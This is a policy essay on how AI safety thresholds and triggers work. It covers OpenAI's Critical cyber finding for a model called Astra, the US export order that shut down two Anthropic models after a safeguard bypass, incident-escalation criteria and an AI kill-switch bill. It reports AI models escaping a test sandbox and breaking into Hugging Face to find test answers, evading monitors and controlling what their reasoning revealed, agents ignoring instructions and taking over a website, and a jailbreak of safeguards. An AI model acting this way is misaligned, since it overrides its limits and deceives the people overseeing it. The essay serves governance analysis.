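On 1 September OpenAI, which had previously been unsure, concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that it is the first model to do so. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws recently found in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and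 used two flaws that nobody had reported.

In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. This is close to the deeper access that Johnston thought the definition might require.

At first the difficulty was finding out what the model could do. Once the tests were in, it was judging whether the results fit the definition, which requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI described successes against a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, so someone had to infer that a model able to break into these could break into many others. The inference is probably right, since the three are among the better-defended kinds of software and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a danger that was delaying its own product.

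### Whether OpenAI had to halt

The framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet "a Critical standard". OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical finding, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

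Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends partly on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the finding of 1 September, OpenAI had already put the new safeguards in place and did not have to halt development. If it began in early August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified the safeguards. It responded to the doubt in August with stricter controls and partial pauses, although the same kind of doubt in February had been enough for it to bring in the High safeguards against misuse.

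OpenAI could reply that it only had to specify the safeguards, which a company can do quickly, before it has finished building them. Outsiders cannot easily judge that reply, because the framework gives examples of safeguards that would meet a High standard but none for a Critical one. This leaves them no earlier text to compare with what OpenAI did in August. The company in effect chose the date of the finding, set the standard and decided that it had met it.

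OpenAI also had to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Some of the evidence was encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried in 56 percent of the tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

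The framework does not establish whether 91.5 percent is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the 2025 version, objected that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that safeguards worked, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That is too harsh on the Critical threshold, which delayed OpenAI's work by weeks, but the complaint is fair about the decision to release. OpenAI's board could have reversed that decision. California's attorney general could argue later that the company had broken its framework, but would have to rely on terms such as "sufficiently".

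### Companies that rewrite their own thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI can also change the rules they apply, as the British government could with Regulation 18B. SB 53 permits such changes. Johnston described the law's demands as adopting a safety plan and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The new version drops the medium level and allows the release of High models with adequate safeguards. This does not by itself show that OpenAI loosened its standard, because the two versions measure different things. Under the old version, OpenAI retested a model after adding safeguards and rated the remaining risk. Under the new one, it rates the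 model's capability without counting the safeguards, then assesses the safeguards separately. A model could therefore count as medium on the old scale and High on the new one without being more dangerous.

Another change, which is easier to criticise, allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first assess that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the reduction and remain more protective than the rival. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

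In the 2025 version, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was in progress, and two weeks later OpenAI applied the old definition to Astra. The delay may have been fortunate, because if OpenAI had changed the definition of Critical a few weeks after admitting that Astra might meet it, critics would have had good reason to suspect that it had tailored the new definition to the model.

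Gallagher reports that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite changed the threshold for automated research and also dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not meet the required safeguards. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Gallagher, Anthropic had already written a separate document to comply with SB 53. That document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The state can therefore enforce the vaguer document, while the more detailed promises remain voluntary.

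These frameworks fit the relocation claim better than any of the government triggers in finance and health, because the company writes the condition, determines whether a model meets it, and can withdraw the promise if the result is too burdensome. But when Anthropic publicly withdrew its promise to pause, anyone could compare the old policy with the new one, and the company had to defend the change. If it had kept the promise but misapplied it, by quietly finding that no model ever crossed a threshold, outsiders would have had much more trouble noticing.

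A numerical limit does not necessarily restrain a company that writes its own rules. Gallagher writes that Elon Musk's company xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. The number was clear, but xAI could still decide which models the limit covered.

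A legislature could keep some of the flexibility of these frameworks and still limit how companies use it. It could apply a revised threshold only to models whose testing begins after the revision, and require an outside body to settle disputes about wording before a model is released. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to have the power to verify and enforce developers' commitments. Gallagher points out that this would achieve little if the commitments were weak, and prefers the arrangement in American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards that companies must meet and the SEC oversees the board.

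## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after judging that its safeguards were strong enough. Three days later the US government overruled that judgement. It had no published threshold for AI models to apply, so it used export-control law. By the end of that evening Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer worldwide.

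Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such uses and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon told Anthropic, and that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities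 of all the leading models, including those made by Anthropic's rivals.

On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company says Anthropic had 90 minutes and had received no earlier warning that the government saw a threat to national security. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that White House officials describe the order as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

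The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer" of the two models to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located (quoted in News Times, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline by 10 p.m.

The letter did not formally restrict American users, but it did apply to foreigners inside the United States. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and, for example, a French engineer working in Chicago, unless she was a permanent resident. It took effect immediately and threatened criminal penalties. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time,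 so it suspended access for everyone.

### The condition in the export rules

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

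The letter cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes as *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The section does set a condition. The bureau may require a licence for specific exports of an item "because there is an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to," military-intelligence work in China, Russia and certain other countries, or for those countries' military-intelligence agencies. Applied to the two models, the reasoning is:

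1. If there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up serving the military intelligence of a listed country, the bureau may require a licence to export it.
2. There is such a risk with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
3. So the bureau may require a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The section does not mention AI, and the word "unacceptable" makes its condition a standard. If a company needs a licence under the section, the bureau reviews any application with "a presumption of denial".

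Lutnick did assert line 2. He wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he gave no evidence for the risk and didn't identify any military-intelligence use the models would make possible. The 1940 order against Robert Liversidge likewise repeated the words of the regulation without giving any facts.

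The letter also cited a 2018 statute on emerging technologies, which allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required" (text from FindLaw). An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The power covers only technology that government agencies have jointly identified as essential to national security, through a process that includes public comment. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He may be right about letters under section 744.22. But if the agencies had not identified Fable 5's technology through the statutory process, it is hard to see how the 2018 provision could support the order.

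### Anthropic's case and the government's

Anthropic complied with the order and disputed it the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the bypass narrow, because the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and no tester had found a method that defeated the safeguards generally. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic later ran the tests on at least eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and every one could write the same exploit code.

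Anthropic objected more broadly that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, the standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that all software has flaws that need patching.

This objection would be decisive if any bypass had been enough to meet the government's standard, but officials also considered the model's capability. One told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed the level Mythos had reached, and that any future model crossing that level would have to go through the government before release. On this view, a bypass of GPT-5.5's safeguards would matter less than the same bypass of Fable 5's, because it would give users access to a weaker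 model. Anthropic compared what the bypass had produced, but officials seem to have worried about what a better one might produce.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. In posts quoted by *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but by Sacks's account "Dario refused" and the government then acted "reluctantly". Sacks found it hard to understand how a company that had called Mythos a cyberweapon could say that a bypass giving access to it was not "serious". The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus also thought Anthropic had invited the order by its own warnings, writing, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand" (quoted in *Anthropic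 disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn, 2026).

That is a fair criticism of the company's marketing, though those warnings were about the model without safeguards, and Anthropic was selling the version with safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

Neither the bypass nor the model's strength shows that a foreign military-intelligence agency was likely to use it, which is what section 744.22 is about. The most relevant evidence would have been a suspicion, reported by Semafor, that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with it.

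Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the part of Commerce that assesses models. Anthropic reports that researchers from the same centre have tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards may still leave too much risk if the model is dangerous enough, but it would help to see the evaluation.

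Some critics suspected that the order was motivated by an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial less convincing by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

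### Where critics could cite the rule

Section 744.22 is public, so lawyers could compare the order with it, and several thought Commerce had exceeded its powers. The main question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. A user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or its source code. The bureau has said that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly have been necessary if the existing rules covered it.

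Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this would be enough, because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though people can reconstruct source code from them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build cyberattack tools, and he finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless states a simpler case for the government, that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology and that a leading AI model has both civilian and military uses.

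The order's scope is also hard to reconcile with the text of Section 744.22. The section concerns a short list of countries and allows a licence requirement for "specific exports", while the letter covered all foreigners, including Britons and Canadians. The government's best answer is probably to rely on the word "diversion", since an agent of a listed country could use an account opened in London. That would justify some controls on users in friendly countries, but the same reasoning could justify a worldwide ban on almost anything.

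These objections concern what Commerce may restrict and how widely, not line 2, the finding that the risk was unacceptable. Critics had very little basis for disputing that finding, because Commerce had not published how much risk it accepts, which abilities it counts or what its tests found. The capability level that the official described to Axios might have served as a condition, but nobody outside the government could read it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Commerce to lift the restrictions. They could argue that the order was unwise, but could not show that the finding was mistaken under the government's own standard. The Midas Project was in a much stronger position in its dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, because it could quote the company's own table.

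Four members of the House, two from each party, tried to get the missing standard in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the "unacceptable risk" and whether Commerce had tested all models in the same way. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to restore access, and who would decide.

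### The return of the models

On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place," he wrote in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic continued to work out with the government which organisations could have Mythos 5.

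In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Neither "alignment" nor "appropriate safeguards" appears in section 744.22. We therefore can't tell from the lifting of the order whether the order was a success or a mistake. The government's defenders can say that it got the bypass fixed in 18 days. Its critics can reply that the bypass never gave anyone a dangerous ability, so fixing it removed no unacceptable risk. To choose between them, we would need to know what risk threshold Commerce was applying on 12 June and how far the new classifier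 had reduced the risk.

### "A serious bypass of safeguards" as a written condition

Suppose Congress had passed a trigger before any of this happened: if someone finds a serious bypass of an AI model's safeguards, the Commerce Secretary may suspend access to the model until the developer has fixed it. Both sides would still have disagreed on 12 June, because they were already arguing over the word "serious". They largely agreed that Amazon had found a bypass and on what Fable 5 had done in response. They would have disagreed about what the condition meant:

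- A bypass is serious if it gives attackers something dangerous that they could not easily get elsewhere.
- A bypass is serious if it shows that the safeguards around a very dangerous model can fail.

This bypass was not serious in the first sense if Anthropic's tests were right, but the government had a reasonable case that it was serious in the second. Neither reading is absurd, so whoever made the determination would have had a real choice, as Tedros did over mpox.

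A drafter could define "serious" in more detail. After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that scores bypasses from 0 to 4. Assessors consider how far a bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other criteria. On Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's bypass would probably score 0. But Anthropic had an interest in the answer when it drafted the scale, and the first criterion assumes the first reading of "serious". The draft also lets assessors raise a score when they judge that it understates the real risk, which would bring back much of the original argument.

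The scale measures each bypass against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same bypass would score 0 today because every security scanner detects it. The condition therefore stays up to date as tools improve, unlike a fixed limit on training compute. The drawback is that if one company released a dangerous model without safeguards, every other company's bypasses would immediately score lower.

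Even with "serious" left undefined, the trigger would have required Commerce to find that this bypass was serious and to explain why the same result from GPT-5.5 was not. Nobody would have needed to argue about whether a chat is an export, or to use a rule about foreigners to shut out Americans. Anthropic would have known from the start that fixing the bypass would end the suspension. It is less certain that a court would have pressed Commerce on its reasons, because judges tend to defer heavily on national security.

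The trigger probably would not have prevented the shutdown, since officials who believed the bypass was serious would have found that the condition held. It might also have tempted officials to declare the condition met for the wrong reason. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were uneasy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China. That worry had nothing to do with a bypass. To act on it under the trigger, officials would have had to look for another power or stretch the word "serious". They would not have needed to stretch it, because the export rules would still have been available.

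Days before the letter, Amodei had asked that the government have the power to block models found, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". His proposal would have added an outside assessor, whose findings the company and the government could both have cited on 12 June. It would not have given Commerce a clearer condition, because section 744.22 also uses "unacceptable". Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would write AI-specific conditions into law.

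An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to build a framework by 1 August under which developers could voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government before release. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the export order, issued ten days later, conflicted with that approach. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Outsiders who think the government has misapplied the framework to a model therefore cannot cite its text.

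## Ten AI incidents run through written escalation criteria

Once a condition is public, people can test it on past cases before anyone has to use it in an emergency. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, which examines whether written criteria catch the AI incidents they are meant to. They drew up their own criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, applied them to ten incidents, and used the results to criticise the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

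An assessor takes the eight criteria in order:

1. **Causation:** was AI a causal factor?
2. **Scope:** does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern:** does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones in a set period? If so, assess them together.
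5. **Harm:** has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread:** does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility:** does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Each incident gets one of three results. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" that no international response is necessary. Anything that meets the criterion for immediate escalation goes straight to "escalate", even if nobody has confirmed any harm, much as governments must report a single case of smallpox to the WHO. Most other incidents are escalated only if the harm is at least Level 4 and crosses borders.

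### The walkthrough

For each incident, the researchers asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed some of the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
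| Thousands of users made sexualised images of people without their consent, using xAI's Grok | Escalate |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of serious mental illness, with reports of hospitalisations and deaths | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
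| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded campaigns of AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of websites planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

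Some of these results follow easily from the criteria. The targeting systems fall under a military exclusion, and AI might have helped to detect the danger in the school shooting but did not cause it.

Other results needed more judgement. The researchers list the coding agent's attack under loss of control, and loss of developer control is a ground for immediate escalation, yet the incident was classed as an alert. This may be because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, but another assessor could have escalated it under the same wording. The espionage case was escalated immediately, although spies who use a model as a tool do not plainly meet any of the three conditions for immediate escalation.

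Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have decided some points differently. They wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and classified them, without asking independent readers to classify the same cases. The study therefore cannot show how often people would agree, or what share of real incidents the criteria would catch. The sample is also slightly smaller than it looks, because one entry in a public incident database counts towards both Russian cases.

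A walkthrough can still show that a rule has a gap, since one clear example is enough, and it can also show why the gap exists. Gomez and colleagues conclude that escalation rules have three layers: data, definitions and trigger logic. Thresholds work only if somebody holds data that would reveal the incident, and if definitions set out what counts as an incident and how to grade the harm. If no scale covers psychological distress, for example, nobody can grade it, so it will never reach Level 4, however carefully someone has drafted the threshold.

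### What the two laws count as an incident

The researchers compared the wording of the AI Act and SB 53 with their own criteria, so the laws' wording is worth checking. They did not run the ten incidents through either law one by one.

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes in full:

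- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
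- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

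Under both laws, the developer is the first to decide whether it must report an incident. California gives it 15 days to report. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

### Waiting for someone to get hurt

Both laws mostly require reporting only after harm has occurred. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may know within hours but is unlikely to see whom the model hurts, because the thieves will run it on their own computers. SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft alone to the state.

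On this point the law is even narrower than Gomez and colleagues suggest. The definition they cite, which also counts property damage, comes from SB 53's whistleblower protections. The definition for incident reports mentions only death or bodily injury. The law's 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers does not broaden the reporting requirement, since it applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident.

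California's legislators chose this result, which may be unwise but did not come from an ambiguous word or an unforeseen case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. One was to limit certain categories "to those that actually result in harm".

In Europe, companies have sometimes reported more than the Act's wording clearly requires. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports that the agents left about 18,000 messages on the site, DSEwiki, which programmers can edit freely. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report.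 But Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit the episode into the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account identifies a breach of fundamental-rights law.

OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems", when a Commission spokesperson spoke to the news site Euractiv. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. OpenAI may have been within the law both times. An unsure company can report out of caution, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models makes this easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

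Hennis notes that the same code tells developers to consider near misses when they review their safety measures, though the Act never mentions near misses. Considering them changed the result for the Moltbook database, which exposed about 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was only Level 2 or 3 because nobody is known to have exploited the tokens on a large scale. The incident would have been discarded without the near-miss criterion, but under that criterion it led to an alert.

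### Thousands of images, each of them minor

At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 a day at that rate. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score Level 2 or 3. If each image counts as a separate incident, an assessor could score every one correctly and never escalate.

The pattern criterion avoids this by letting the assessor treat the images as one incident with a common cause. The EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms similarly require a firm to add together failures with the same root cause.

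Grouping is sensible, but someone has to decide how broad each group should be. The images could form one incident because they came from one feature of one product. A broader group might include images from every image generator, and a narrower one only the images of a particular victim. Gomez and colleagues allow technical, capability-related and contextual causes, each with its own time window, which leaves the assessor much choice.

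Grading the images as a group was harder still. The researchers write in one passage that the images together reach Level 4 or 5, but in another that the case never reached Level 4 in any single category of harm. It scored Level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine scores. Yet the case escalated at the step that requires Level 4. The researchers seem to have judged the harm severe, partly because regulators had treated it that way, and let that judgement override the written scale. They were probably right about the harm.

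SB 53 would not have covered the images, because they involved neither bodily injury nor a catastrophic risk. The AI Act comes closer to grouping than Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. It defines a "widespread infringement", which can cover the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three EU countries, and *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a report within two days. But under the Commission's draft guidance, this requirement applies only to infringements that are also serious incidents. The article also covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and an image generator may well not be one.

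### Conditions that developers cannot test

A breach of duties "intended to protect fundamental rights" is hard for an engineer to check for. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer would have to list all the relevant duties, work out what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. They make a similar complaint about "serious harm to a person's health", since developers have no measure of seriousness.

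The Commission's draft guidance partly answers them, though it covers only high-risk systems. Serious harm to health includes anything that puts a person in hospital, and psychological disease that impairs day-to-day functioning. Damage to property should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price to count as serious. A breach of rights counts only if it significantly interferes with those rights "on a large scale", for example when a recruitment system excludes people because of their ethnicity. The guidance helps with plain cases but does not specify how many people make a large scale.

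Numerical thresholds can also leave gaps. Gomez and colleagues imagine a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but stays below SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Their example works, but those figures are part of the definition of catastrophic risk and do not apply to every kind of incident. A developer must report losing control of a frontier model if the model injures even one person.

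They prefer the approach in the EU's financial rules, which use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or losses above €100,000. A firm can measure all of these. It is less obvious what an AI developer would count for manipulation, where the people affected may not know that anything has happened.

### Harm that never starts or stops

Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these conditions. But if ChatGPT makes some of these people worse, the harm is not an event, because it has no clear start or end and occurs in many countries at once.

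A trigger written for events works badly here. If the weekly figure meets the condition, the emergency is permanent, and officials will soon stop responding to it. If it does not, half a million people can be at risk every week without triggering a response.

The researchers propose to watch for abnormal change instead, as banks do with fraud. A bank expects some losses and investigates when they exceed a set tolerance. For AI, developers would first agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, and then report when the rate rises too far above a baseline. In its simplest form, the condition would be:

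- report if r > b × (1 + t)

Here r is the current rate, b is the baseline and t is the tolerance. With a baseline of 0.07 percent and a tolerance of 25 percent, a developer would report at a rate of 0.0875 percent. If the number of users stayed the same, that would be about 625,000 people a week.

Anyone could check this arithmetic, but someone still has to choose b and t. Setting the baseline at 0.07 percent means accepting the present half a million as normal. If the rate then rose by 20 percent a year and the baseline stayed fixed, the developer would have to report in the second year, when the rate would be 44 percent higher. If the baseline were always the previous year's rate, the developer would never have to report, although the rate would more than double in four years.

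The measured rate may also jump overnight, without any change in users' health, because the developer has improved the program that detects signs of illness. Someone must then judge whether the rise is real.

People can argue openly about a baseline in advance, as they can about the 7 percent threshold for a trading halt. But Gomez and colleagues warn that, without common definitions, each developer will in effect set its own baseline. That would be much like a company writing its own capability thresholds. Regulators could set the baseline instead, but they would need far more data than they now have.

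### Unforeseen cases and missing evidence

Hart traced the uncertainty of rules to unforeseen facts and to the aims those facts left unsettled. Continuing psychological harm fits his account well. People who write incident rules tend to picture an accident or an attack, so they have not decided how much ongoing harm to tolerate. When they encounter such harm, they have to decide what the rule is for.

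The ricin plot poses a different problem. The first criterion is whether AI was a causal factor, and its meaning was clear. But nobody had confirmed whether the accused had used AI, and the accused already had some knowledge of poisons, so the incident was discarded. Hart's "ignorance of fact" was a rule-maker's ignorance of the future. Here the unknown fact was in the past, and better wording could not have supplied it.

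Some of the Russian influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that only national intelligence work and investigative journalism uncovered them. A law that relied on developers' reports would have missed these campaigns even if it had defined them perfectly.

More often, only the developer can see the danger, and it has the least incentive to report it. It can keep a trigger from operating by saying nothing, even without a vague word or a final ruling to rely on. A legislature can reduce this power by giving inspectors access to the developer's logs and protecting employees who report danger, which would probably do more than rewriting the definition again.

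## Emergency shutdown bills tested on the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could attack software. The models left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test answers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but there was no sign of tampering with public models.

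Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and two days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to this incident and to the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. But the bill text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The drafters had probably not heard of the incident, so it is a fair test of their wording, just as a toy car tests a ban on vehicles that was written without toys in mind.

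The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, since elected to chair the House Democratic Caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

### Four kinds of "covered incident"

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, which can include shutting the system down. An event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) It must also be one of four things:

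- "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" the system
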